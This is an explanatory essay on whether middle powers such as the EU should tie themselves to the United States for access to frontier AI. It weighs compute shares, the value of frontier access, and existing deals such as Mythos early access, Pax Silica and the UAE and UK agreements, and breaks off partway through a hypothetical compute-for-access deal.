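# Should a middle power integrate with a leading AI nation to share the benefits of aligned superintelligence?

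## What choice does a middle power face?

In debates about artificial intelligence, a middle power is an advanced economy that has money, scientists and a large market but does not develop the most capable AI systems. The usual examples are the European Union and its members, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. They depend mainly on a few companies under United States jurisdiction for the strongest systems. If those systems keep improving, and especially if they come to outperform people at most intellectual work, much of a middle power's income and security will depend on terms that others set. Its government can try to get good terms from the leading AI nation, build its own systems, or try to change the AI race itself.

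Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what makes a middle power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual criteria: material and military strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, and how a country's own diplomats describe it. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. The policy analyst Anton Leicht uses it for the most advanced economies outside the US and China. Schwab and colleagues drop the wealth test and exclude countries that host a frontier developer, so their definition includes Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile. Leicht's definition better suits the question of integration, since a country needs something to offer before it can bargain. Some cases are unclear under either definition. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose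 models, though by estimated computing effort both fall short of the 10²⁶ training operations at which a 2025 California law starts to treat a model as frontier.

### Frontier AI, superintelligence and alignment

Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier last year may be among the cheaper ones now. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, and nobody has built it. Much of the policy literature deals with a lower threshold, artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) define AGI as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, but stress that this is very uncertain.

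An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend. For a middle power, it also matters a great deal whose intentions those are. A superintelligence that faithfully serves a company in San Francisco or an administration in Washington could still leave Europeans with very little. A middle power can therefore share in the benefits of aligned superintelligence only if somebody solves the technical problem of alignment and whoever controls the resulting system passes on the gains.

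Integration means tying a country's AI resources and policy to a leading nation's effort in exchange for access, benefits or influence. It ranges from a supply contract with political backing to membership of a joint project.

### Who leads now

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the strongest models. In a late-2026 count in the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tech race*, 63 of the world's 64 best large language models are American or Chinese. Europe's single entry, Mistral's Large 4, is a poor showing because a list that long reaches well below the frontier.

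Companies train and run AI models on compute, meaning chips and data centres. Training a frontier model takes a large cluster of specialised chips, and serving it to customers takes more capacity as use grows. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI, argues that owning a meaningful share of the world's compute would also help protect a continent's access to models, because foreigners would think twice about restricting that access.

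By a round estimate, the US has about 80 per cent of the world's AI compute and Europe about 5 per cent. The European figure holds up reasonably well. Europe 2031 assumes roughly 5 per cent, down from the 6 to 7 per cent that analysts reported for early 2025. Negele and colleagues give the EU nearly 5 per cent, from a data set that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers and over-represents government machines. Neither number is precise, but the order of magnitude is hard to dispute. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than one site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. The other middle powers do not make up the difference. In Epoch AI's data on large clusters from May 2025, Japan is as marginal as Germany and France.

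The American figure looks a few points high. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, published a new estimate that uses customs records. Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, as the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, so trade data can show where the chips go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the US and about 10 per cent in China. Epoch's yearly figures, as reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, show the American share rising from 60–63 per cent in 2022–2024 to about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

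Some forecasters start from a much higher US share. An earlier draft of Europe 2031's forecast cites the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which assumed that the US held 87 per cent in 2026 and that all countries outside the US and China together held about 2 per cent.

| Estimate | What it measures | US | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negele and colleagues | Performance of known AI supercomputers, 2025 | about 75% | 14% | nearly 5% (EU only) |
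| Epoch AI | Compute supplied from 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | about 10% | at most 18% |
| Europe 2031 | Power capacity of AI data centres, 2026 | at most 84% | about 11% | roughly 5% |
| AI Futures Project, cited by Europe 2031 | Assumed share, 2026 | 87% | 11% | at most 2% |

The entries marked "at most" are what remains after subtracting the known shares, so they include other countries. Europe 2031 notes that measuring computing performance instead of power lowers China's share from 11.5 per cent to about 5, since Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. The change hardly affects the comparison between Europe and the US, because both run the same hardware.

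Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while Europe 2031 assumes about 2.2-fold now. At either rate, another year in which the US received 78 per cent of deliveries would raise its cumulative share in Epoch's data only to 75 or 76 per cent, still short of 80. It is therefore safer to say that about three-quarters of the world's AI compute is on American soil and that the share is rising.

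Counting by owner gives a different answer. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That excludes SpaceX, whose Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest AI data centre in the world. The figure of 80 per cent may well be right for American-owned compute, including what is located abroad.

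A middle power should distinguish between what its firms do in the AI supply chain and what happens on its territory. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) link Swiss companies to nine positions in the chain but Swiss territory to only one. For Vietnam, they find one position for its firms and four on its territory. They caution that neither kind of connection is enough to establish government control. Google DeepMind, for example, is a leading laboratory in London, but it belongs to an American company. Similarly, a data centre that an American firm runs in Norway adds to Europe's 5 per cent without giving any European government a say over the models inside it. By contrast, the US government can exert influence beyond its borders, because its export controls (laws that let a government forbid the transfer of a technology to foreigners) affect which countries can buy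 advanced chips.

This will not change much under present plans. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's share will rise to 8 per cent in 2028, then fall back to slightly above 5 per cent by 2031, when the US would have a little under 70 per cent. Most of the shift would go to China and to places such as the Gulf, India and South Korea.

### An early statement of the choice

In 2025 an EU citizen described the dilemma in an online forum discussion of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The commenter saw little value in rules that only the EU imposes, because the leading companies are all based elsewhere and might leave the EU market if compliance became too burdensome. In the commenter's view, these companies are limited by compute, and soon by energy, but not by money, so losing European sales would not change any company's safety policy in a fast, nearly winner-take-all race.

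The commenter then considered two cases. If alignment is hard and the EU imposes strict rules, the companies leave or withhold their latest models, and the race goes on without Europe. Somebody still builds an unaligned system, which could be catastrophic for everyone, including Europeans, so the rules achieve nothing. If alignment is easy, the companies still leave, and aligned AI creates a utopia somewhere else, perhaps in the US, while the EU is left in a technological "stone age".

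The commenter concluded from this that the EU had two viable strategies. It could integrate fully with the American effort in return for a guarantee of equal benefits from aligned superintelligence, which might also let European safety laboratories take part in discussions of alignment. Or it could develop an autonomous European leader, strong in both capabilities and alignment research, and negotiate with the US and China as an equal. The second strategy would require deregulation and huge investment in data centres and nuclear power. The commenter thought it probably unrealistic in the short term, which leaves integration as the favourite more or less by default.

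The argument applies its two cases, hard and easy alignment, only to strict regulation and not to the two strategies meant to replace it. Integration offers Europe a guaranteed share of the benefits of aligned superintelligence and a seat in alignment research, and the value of each depends on the case. If alignment is hard, there may be no benefits to share, and only the seat has value. If alignment is easy, the guarantee matters far more than the seat, but it depends on a partner that no longer needs much from Europe. An autonomous European leader would give Europeans their own source of the benefits if alignment is easy, but would add another competitor to a dangerous race if it is hard, unless its alignment research helped everybody.

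The commenter also assumes that strict rules drive the companies away. Another participant objected that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already the main signatories of the code, so its terms would reach the firms that mattered; others doubted that the companies had committed themselves. Schwab and colleagues report a later form of the dispute. One side holds that a developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and give European customers fuller documentation, which costs little because the expensive part, the model, already exists. The other side replies that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market costs so much that the code becomes a worldwide baseline for those who sign. The companies do not leave in either account. The commenter has better grounds to fear that a developer will hold back some models, or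 that a government will forbid their export, than that companies will generally leave a market as large as the EU.

Researchers have since described much the same dilemma. Negele and colleagues warn that the EU risks having to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic marginalisation. Leicht, in Schwab and colleagues' summary, agrees with the commenter that middle powers cannot do much to constrain frontier development through domestic law. He also considers the drive for sovereignty a miscalibrated reflex that leaves these countries on a "permanent periphery", and thinks they would do better to govern how AI is deployed. French President Emmanuel Macron has drawn the opposite conclusion. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* reports that in September 2026 he invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power and investment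 in a "third way" between the US and China.

### The courses open to a middle power

A middle power has five broad options. Besides full integration with the leading AI nation and full autonomy, it could strike smaller bargains with the leader or try to slow the race.

- It can buy access to frontier systems as an ordinary customer, and keep open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download, but which trail the best systems) as a fallback.
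- It can trade assets that the leader wants, such as sites and electricity for data centres, for an access guarantee, a commitment that it may go on using frontier systems on stated terms.
- It can join a common project under US leadership, with an agreed share of the benefits and perhaps a place in the alignment work.
- It can build an independent capability, alone or in a coalition, so that it can train and run near-frontier systems without another state's permission.
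- It can press for a slowdown or a halt, so that nobody builds superintelligence before people know how to align it.

Governments can combine these options, and some already do. The UK, for example, has taken several steps that don't commit it to a single course. It hosted the first international AI summit, at Bletchley, and its AI Security Institute has wide access to leading American models for testing. Negele and colleagues record that it has also negotiated a technology agreement with the US involving £31 billion of investment in British AI infrastructure, and set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million.

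Some options are hard to combine. A government that joins an American project to build superintelligence will have trouble campaigning for a halt to it, and a grid connection that goes to a foreign developer's data centre cannot also power a national one. Timing limits the combinations too. A country can start buying access at once, but large data centres take years to build. Europe 2031 assumes that if Europe decided in 2026 to build far more capacity, most of it would come online in 2030 or 2031. On that schedule, a government that buys access now and builds only if the terms turn bad would have to accept those terms for about four years.

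## How much does access to the most capable AI systems matter to a country?

Four years on bad terms with the leading AI nation would hurt a country only if the systems it could not get were worth much more to it than those it could. The frontier premium is this difference in value between the best AI systems and open or cheap alternatives. To integrate, the country gives up sites, electricity and some freedom of policy, and the best systems usually cost more to run. Integration benefits the country only if the frontier premium exceeds the extra running cost and the value of these concessions combined.

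The advantage of having the most capable model also depends on the use. A firm that sorts invoices may gain nothing from a better model once an older one sorts them correctly, but an agency that defends a power grid against hackers may need a model at least as good as the one the hackers use.

### The case for a large premium

The most widely discussed case for a very large premium is *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), a work of fiction about a French official at the European Commission and her friend, a German founder in Silicon Valley. The early chapters retell real events from 2025 and early 2026, and from mid-2026 the plot is a guess at where the trends lead.

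Access to the most capable AI systems is limited by scarce compute. Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031, a twelvefold increase. In this forecast, growth still slows each year because chipmakers cannot expand fast enough, mainly for lack of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Demand exceeds supply, so not everyone can get the compute they want.

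Europe 2031 describes a hypothetical 2027 in which Germany and France propose that critical public services use only European AI. Then someone releases an open model as strong as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic system with exceptional hacking ability, and a wave of ransomware follows. Organisations that have already switched to weaker European systems cannot defend themselves. The attacks ease only when the US and China both ban open frontier models, which also takes away Europe's fallback.

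In 2029 the shortage of capacity for running frontier models becomes critical. The US sorts countries into tiers and keeps most of the capacity for itself and a few allies. Most of Europe is put in the second tier, and American cloud companies halve its allocation. The EU votes on using its strongest trade weapon but falls short of the required majority. European growth then falls well behind American growth. By 2030 the leading US AI company is buying distressed European carmakers and toolmakers and turning their plants into robot factories, while unemployment and French public debt climb. A year later the US demands control of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, and Europe must become an American protectorate, side with China or accept isolation.

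Each step needs something different to be true:

- For compute to stay scarce, demand must outrun supply until at least 2029.
- For rationing to hit Europe, Washington must put American users ahead of paying allies, and Europe must fail to deter it.
- For growth to diverge, the rationed systems must raise output far more than anything Europe can still run, and firms elsewhere must adopt them within a few years.
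- For Europe to lose its sovereignty, the income gap must turn into foreign control, through takeovers, debt or military dependence.

If each of the four steps had a 70 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be 24 per cent. But the steps are linked, because very fast progress in AI would make all of the first three more likely. Even a one-in-four chance of this outcome would justify substantial precautions.

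One step in the scenario soon looked less far-fetched. *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that within days of the scenario's publication, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign users' access to its most advanced models. Maximilian Negele, who co-wrote the scenario, attributes the order partly to an ongoing quarrel between the government and Anthropic, and partly to a real worry that users could get round the model's safeguards. Neither reason involves scarce compute, the cause in the scenario. The order is good evidence that Washington can withdraw access at short notice, but it doesn't show how much a country loses when that happens.

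### What the critics dispute

Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, shares the authors' frustration with slow European policy, but she objects that they dramatise the harm of ignoring a real danger and leave out the harm that could come from acting on a false one.

Kaltheuner first doubts that change will be fast. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly and unevenly, as earlier transformative technologies did. Kaltheuner also doubts that the leaders can stay far ahead. Other models have gained the capabilities of the best ones within months, so keeping a wide lead would require AI that speeds up its own development. Finally, she argues that a country using frontier AI keeps only the gains left after model developers and cloud companies take their share. Juijn and colleagues assume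 that this remainder is large, but she finds no argument for that in their text.

Europe 2031 proposes that Europe host 15 per cent of the world's AI compute by 2031, which comes to about 55 gigawatts. Kaltheuner estimates that running this capacity continuously would use some 480 terawatt-hours a year, more than Germany's entire electricity consumption in 2024. She compares the target with the 2 gigawatts that Europe has today. That overstates what the policy would add, because Europe 2031 already forecasts almost 21 gigawatts by 2031 from existing and announced projects. The policy would therefore add about 34 gigawatts, or roughly 300 terawatt-hours a year. That is still a huge demand on a strained grid, and the addition could be larger because developers may never build some of the announced sites.

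A second critic, Von Thun, grants in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong* that some tasks may always need the best model, but expects slightly weaker, cheaper models to be good enough for most of the everyday business work that matters to European productivity. He also points out that in the story, America has the best AI and its people are miserable. Protesters fill the streets, inequality rises sharply, and the government hands out cash and guaranteed jobs to buy time. It seems a country can have a large frontier premium in its national accounts while its citizens see little of it.

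Weiler (2026) responds to the narrative in *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. She objects that the narrative leaves its assumptions implicit, and sketches other stories that fit the known facts equally well. In one, imitators copy frontier advances so easily that losing the newest American models barely affects European industry. In another, Europe weakens its environmental and labour standards to get data centres built, but still depends on US companies.

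Europe 2031's *About* (2026) had already conceded part of this. It says that the storyline is not a prediction and that it expects to have got things wrong. It also says that the story focuses on European sovereignty at the expense of other AI risks, on the view that a Europe without leverage cannot reduce those risks either. This is a fair defence of a story but a weaker one of its recommendations, which need the story's assumptions to be likely, or at least likely enough to insure against.

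In his debate with Kaltheuner, hosted by Jahangir, Negele accepts that models may become commodities, meaning interchangeable products that compete on price. He replies that compute would still matter because it determines how much a country can run any model. His point is sound, but it changes the argument, because if models were commodities, Europe would need chips and electricity and have little reason to pay for privileged access to anyone's best system. Kaltheuner answers that most of the profit would then go to the owners of the computing infrastructure, who under the scenario's plan would largely be American companies. Negele would welcome European owners but says they are not building enough, so Europe should also let American companies build on its soil.

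### How far behind are the alternatives?

Epoch AI, cited by Kaltheuner, estimates that the gap between frontier models and those behind them shrank from one or two years in 2023–24 to an average of three to four months by mid-2026. The gap varies widely between tasks. Kaltheuner also cautions that such estimates rely on benchmarks, standard tests that developers have in mind when they train their models, so a model with a high score may not be as useful at work as its score suggests.

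The most important alternatives are open-weight models, since a country can keep running them whatever a foreign government decides. When Kaltheuner wrote, GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched or came within a few points of the then-current OpenAI and Anthropic models on many benchmarks. Anton Leicht estimates that open models lag the leading ones by about four months but expects the gap to grow. Trailing developers have learned partly by observing the leading models and training on their output, which gets harder when the best models are no longer sold publicly.

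One common way to measure AI progress is by the length of task a system can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. If this length doubles every four months, a system four months behind the leader can do tasks half as long, and a system twelve months behind can do tasks one-eighth as long. In general, with a lag of L months and a doubling time of D months, the follower's task length is 2^(−L/D) times the leader's.

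| Lag behind the leader | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 71% | 79% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 35% | 50% |
| 24 months | 1.6% | 12.5% | 25% |

The same lag matters more when progress is faster. If the leader's AI can handle 16-hour tasks and that length doubles every four months, a follower four months behind can handle 8-hour tasks, and one twelve months behind can handle 2-hour tasks.

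The scenario also includes a ban on open models. Kaltheuner thinks a ban is unlikely because Beijing would be giving up its best means of spreading Chinese AI, and she notes that nobody can recall weights already published. Both points are reasonable, though Negele reports that China has begun to restrict access to certain open models. Published weights would remain available after a ban, but they would stop improving. In the same example, if the leader was at 16 hours and the best open model at 8 when the ban took effect, a year later the leader would be at 128 hours and the open model still at 8. The lag would have grown from four months to sixteen. Published models would therefore remain useful for a while after a ban, and how long would depend on how fast the frontier advanced.

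However, a model that can do longer tasks does not necessarily create more economic value. A business gains only if long tasks limit its output, and an older model can do many long jobs once they are split into short ones. Researchers often quote the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, so somebody still has to check the work. A model that does twice as much at five times the price may also not be worth buying.

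The measure can also understate the harm of a lag. In cybersecurity, a defender with an 8-hour model may lose to an attacker with a 16-hour one, even if 8 hours would have seemed impressive a year earlier. Research is somewhere in between. For example, Leicht argues that discovering a new material a few months early is worth little if production takes 24 months to start anyway. But if factories become automated and each round of design and testing takes weeks, the country with the better model starts every round earlier, and its lead compounds. A rival with a few months' head start might also patent the discoveries first.

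With a lag of three or four months, access to the most capable AI systems probably offers a modest advantage for most office and factory work today, and a large one for defence against hackers. A middle power should be willing to give up a lot for access in a few sensitive fields. It has reason to give up much less for general commercial use, unless the lag grows or AI starts to speed up industrial research.

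### Could access alone be enough?

Even if the premium is very large, a country might do well as just a customer. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects that superintelligence would by default make the US economically dominant, and mentions a world in which the US produces 99 per cent of output. But it also offers an argument that guaranteed access could be enough to keep middle powers economically relevant, perhaps indefinitely.

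The argument is that AI needs complementary inputs to produce anything of value: factories, physical labour, expert know-how, relationships with suppliers and trusted brands. An AI system may design a better pump, but somebody still has to make, sell and install it. Developers therefore share the gains from AI with the owners of these inputs. Forethought claims that AI companies will capture only a minority of the surplus (what is left after costs), and that most of the surplus will arise outside the US, because most of the complementary inputs are there.

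How much of the surplus reaches countries outside the US depends heavily on the first claim. If AI companies capture a share c of the surplus and the rest is spread in proportion to complementary inputs, countries outside the US receive (1 − c) × w, where w is their share of those inputs. As an illustration, if w is 70 per cent, they receive 56 per cent of the surplus when c is 20 per cent, but only 14 per cent when c is 80 per cent. A country with 5 per cent of the world's complementary inputs would receive 4 per cent of the surplus in the first case and 1 per cent in the second.

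Forethought gives two reasons to hope that c stays low. Producers of general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small part of the value they created, and several frontier developers with similar products may push each other's prices down. The second reason holds only if the developers keep competing, the US government lets them compete for foreign customers, and those customers can switch. Kaltheuner describes a newer argument, by Narayanan and a co-author, that AI companies are trying to avoid price competition by selling "digital workers" so deeply embedded in a client's operations that removing them would cost too much. Developers could then take a large share of the value even if the underlying models were nearly identical.

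The second claim holds only if the inputs stay scarce and stay where they are. Capable robots would make human labour less scarce, and AI may learn much of what experts know. The US could also build its own factories once AI made them more valuable. Ownership matters too. If an American company buys a German toolmaker, as in the scenario's account of 2030, the wages and some of the tax stay in Germany, but the profit and the industrial data go to the buyer. Forethought therefore advises middle powers to build more factories, robots, batteries and chips, and does not base its whole strategy on access.

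This hope is in tension with the case for a large premium. Access is worth most to a customer country when American developers compete fiercely but everyone else is far behind. The country may have access but keep little of the gain if a single developer dominates. If open models catch up, it keeps most of the gain but no longer needs anyone to guarantee its access.

### From access to output

Access to the most capable models helps a country only if it uses them. In their chapter on late 2025, Juijn and colleagues describe how Commission officials effectively could not use Claude or ChatGPT on their work devices because the institution considered these tools a data-protection risk. The officials had to use an in-house tool built around a few open models instead, so they gained nothing from the frontier models' greater capabilities.

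At the other extreme, the same chapter describes software developers in San Francisco who spend thousands of dollars a month on coding agents and leave work for them to finish overnight. The official tells her colleagues in Brussels about the productivity gains, and one of them asks whether any serious studies support her. This is a good question, though the chapter presents it as complacency. A programmer who writes three times as much code has not produced three times as much software, because others have to review the code, fit it into a product and release it, and customers have to want the result. If any of these steps was already the bottleneck, more code mostly adds to the backlog. Even if a firm does produce more software, its earnings may not rise to match, since competitors with the same tools may force it to pass the savings on to customers.

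AI companies' finances are ambiguous evidence of how much frontier AI matters to a country. Kaltheuner notes that the leading developers have together lost tens of billions of dollars on frontier models, although individual companies have recently reported profits. She takes the losses as a reason to doubt that owning frontier models enriches a country. But the losses may benefit customer countries, because a developer that sells below cost leaves some of the value with its users. Prices may rise later, and Kaltheuner argues in the debate with Negele that firms will then have to be much more selective about which tasks justify using the largest model.

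When adoption is slow, a middle power can also gain more by speeding it up than by getting newer models. Suppose a country's firms take two years to reorganise their work around a new model. Doing it in one would gain them twelve months, three times as much as closing a four-month gap in the models. Better training, more flexible procurement and permission to use the tools would help, and none of these requires a deal with Washington. Cyber defence is the main exception, because an attacker can use a new model on the day it becomes available.

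## What deals for access to US systems exist or have been proposed?

Cyber defence is also where money stopped being enough to buy the best system. A European bank can subscribe to most American models on much the same terms as an American bank, but to use Claude Mythos in spring 2026, it had to be on a list that Anthropic drew up. Several other arrangements now fall between an open sale and a jointly owned project, and the table lists them from the loosest tie to the closest.

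| Arrangement | What the middle power's side gives | What it gets | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | Money | Models on general sale | Either party, or Washington |
| Selected early access | Proof of good security | A model that others cannot buy | The developer, or Washington |
| Pax Silica | Cooperation on supply chains and export enforcement | Consultation, easier investment | Any member |
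| AI export package | An order for a complete American system | Chips, models, support, perhaps credit | Suppliers or Washington; the buyer, at a high cost |
| Bilateral agreement | Investment, sites, tighter export controls | Chips, data centres, joint research | Either government |
| Compute-for-access deal | A site and electricity | Reserved capacity and an access guarantee | Depends on the contract, but Washington can override it |

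### Buying on the open market

An ordinary customer owes the supplier only the fee and can leave when the subscription runs out, but the supplier can also raise the price or retire the model. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes how a country can use this loose arrangement as a strategy, which it calls hedging. Its example is Japan, which relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies for compute and frontier models while investing in Japanese-language models for government services. Hedging takes skilled officials, because a ministry that builds everything around one company's interfaces and data formats loses the ability to leave, often without noticing.

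Buying access works as long as the leader wants to sell. Leicht pointed out in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (2025) that Washington had not decided what winning the AI race meant. If the US treats AI like oil, it gains by selling widely, and a middle power only needs exports to pay for access. If it treats AI like a weapon, it keeps the best models for trusted partners. Leicht also describes a hybrid, in which the leader sells but attaches conditions that draw the buyer into its camp. Most of the arrangements in the table are hybrids.

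For now, American law leaves the market fairly open to allies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a rule in force since 19 November formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exports of model weights (a model's trained parameters). The government had already said it would not enforce the old rule. Data centres in allied countries can generally buy American chips without a licence. The main exception, described in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), is that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. That is the capacity of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, so a mid-sized cloud provider in Frankfurt could exceed the threshold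 with a single customer.

### Early access for selected organisations

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, most of them American, when it launched the model in April 2026, because it feared that hackers would misuse it. Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere asked for access, or at least for a briefing on the weaknesses the model had found. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*. The countries reportedly include Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India and much of western Europe. The new participants included NATO, the payments network SWIFT, Samsung and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

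Anthropic says it picked organisations where a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access, Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* reports. The early participants used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Some of the benefit goes to people who never use the model, because when SWIFT fixes a flaw, every bank on its network is safer.

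The arrangement is between a company and the organisations it selects, so it gives no country a right to access. Some organisations in Germany have access, but the German government cannot extend it to a hospital or a water company. The US government can also interrupt access. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to suspend foreign nationals' access to a more widely released version of Mythos, the American firms Dragos and Cisco kept the preview but ENISA lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

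### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that aims to secure the supply chain behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Eight countries attended its first meeting in Washington in December 2025: Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, the UK, Israel, Australia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 members as of June 2026, including the EU, Germany, India, Norway and Sweden. Canada is not on that list, and France is included only through the EU.

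Joining Pax Silica, the US-led alliance on AI supply chains, requires little of a government. In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, governments affirm a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and agree that their economic security depends on a reliable supply chain. ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) noted in June that the alliance had so far rested on declarations of principle. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives better coordination and new opportunities for European business as reasons for signing. In The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026), a UAE minister is more specific, saying he expects members to get faster US review of their investments and "seats on the table".

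On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco. They were the US, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK, so neither the EU nor any of its member states took part. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), describes the technologies and infrastructure that the signatories want to protect. They resolve to set up working groups on subjects such as supply-chain security and adoption in key sectors. They mention "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" only in the preamble, where they recognise its importance. The declaration uses the term "super intelligence" throughout, but according to a footnote, for some participants it simply means artificial intelligence.

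On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, announced its new chip rule. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop restricted countries from renting computing power they are not allowed to import. The rule also affects some of the governments that had just signed. Advanced chips bound for Singapore now need a licence unless the recipient is an American company or otherwise qualifies for an exception. Israeli chip designers cannot get "authorized" status, and Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for any that don't already have a separate approval. Membership in Pax Silica may help a government hear about such rules early, but it doesn't exempt anyone from them.

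### American packages for export

The Trump administration also wants to sell AI as a complete system. An executive order of July 2025 required the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. The government supports the packages it selects with diplomacy and federal finance. The buyer gets a system that works from the start, possibly with a low-interest loan.

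In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state behind Pax Silica, explained its purpose by saying that winning the race requires making American-led systems the global default. This goal gives buyers some protection, because a country that wants market share has a reason to offer good terms and keep the service running. The protection is strongest while the buyer can still choose another supplier. Once its ministries run on American chips, cloud services and models, it would have to replace all of them to leave. Chatham House therefore advises governments to use what they have to offer, such as energy, location or market access, when they align with a superpower.

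### The Emirati and British agreements

The UAE has gone furthest. It agreed on a framework for AI cooperation with the US in May 2025 and is now building a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, a project with OpenAI. Its first 200 megawatts were almost finished in October 2026, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*. At full size, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). In November, OpenAI signed further agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment institutions and energy companies, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across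 energy, government, investment*).

The arrangement's main legal basis is a July 2026 BIS rule, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). UAE government agencies can import advanced AI chips without a licence, but government-owned corporations can do so only if BIS approves them individually. American AI companies on an approved list can import chips for their UAE subsidiaries. Two UAE-based AI companies also have approval, but to keep it they must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Everyone else in the country still needs a licence, and the November rule does not change this structure.

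The condition on the two companies is remarkable, because Washington apparently trusts them with US chips on the understanding that they will soon be American. The European equivalent would be a rule that let Mistral import chips freely if it moved its headquarters to the US. Before the rule appeared, Chatham House saw the UAE as having aligned itself from a position of strength and become a valued partner instead of a vassal. The UAE's money and energy did win it privileges that few countries have, but those privileges go to named recipients chosen by BIS.

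BIS could also withdraw them quickly, because export rules of this kind are exempt from the usual American requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delay before they take effect. The July rule took effect the day the government first made it public, four days before its formal publication.

Britain's agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025, is much looser. It is a memorandum of understanding, so it creates no legal obligations. It covers joint work on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, but does not promise Britain any particular model or quantity of chips. American companies announced most of the £31 billion of investment mentioned earlier around the time the deal was signed. In December 2025 the US suspended work under the deal because it was unhappy with progress in separate trade talks, in which British food standards and digital services tax were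 sticking points.

Britain gave up less than the UAE, and no British firm had to become American. Britain also gets considerable access without a treaty. British organisations had access to Mythos before the June extension, and the AI Security Institute tests American models before release because the developers find its work useful. This kind of access can last a long time between friendly countries, but it is hard to rely on in a dispute because Britain has no clause to invoke when the other side stops cooperating.

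### Inside a compute-for-access deal

*Europe 2031* proposes a compute-for-access deal in which Europe would offer large cloud companies energy and fast permits in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. Chatham House recommends that countries with a speciality in the AI supply chain make a similar trade for long-term access to models or compute.

Suppose a European government offers an American developer a site for a one-gigawatt data centre. In return, it asks for a fifth of the capacity and a guarantee that the country can use the developer's best models for fifteen years.

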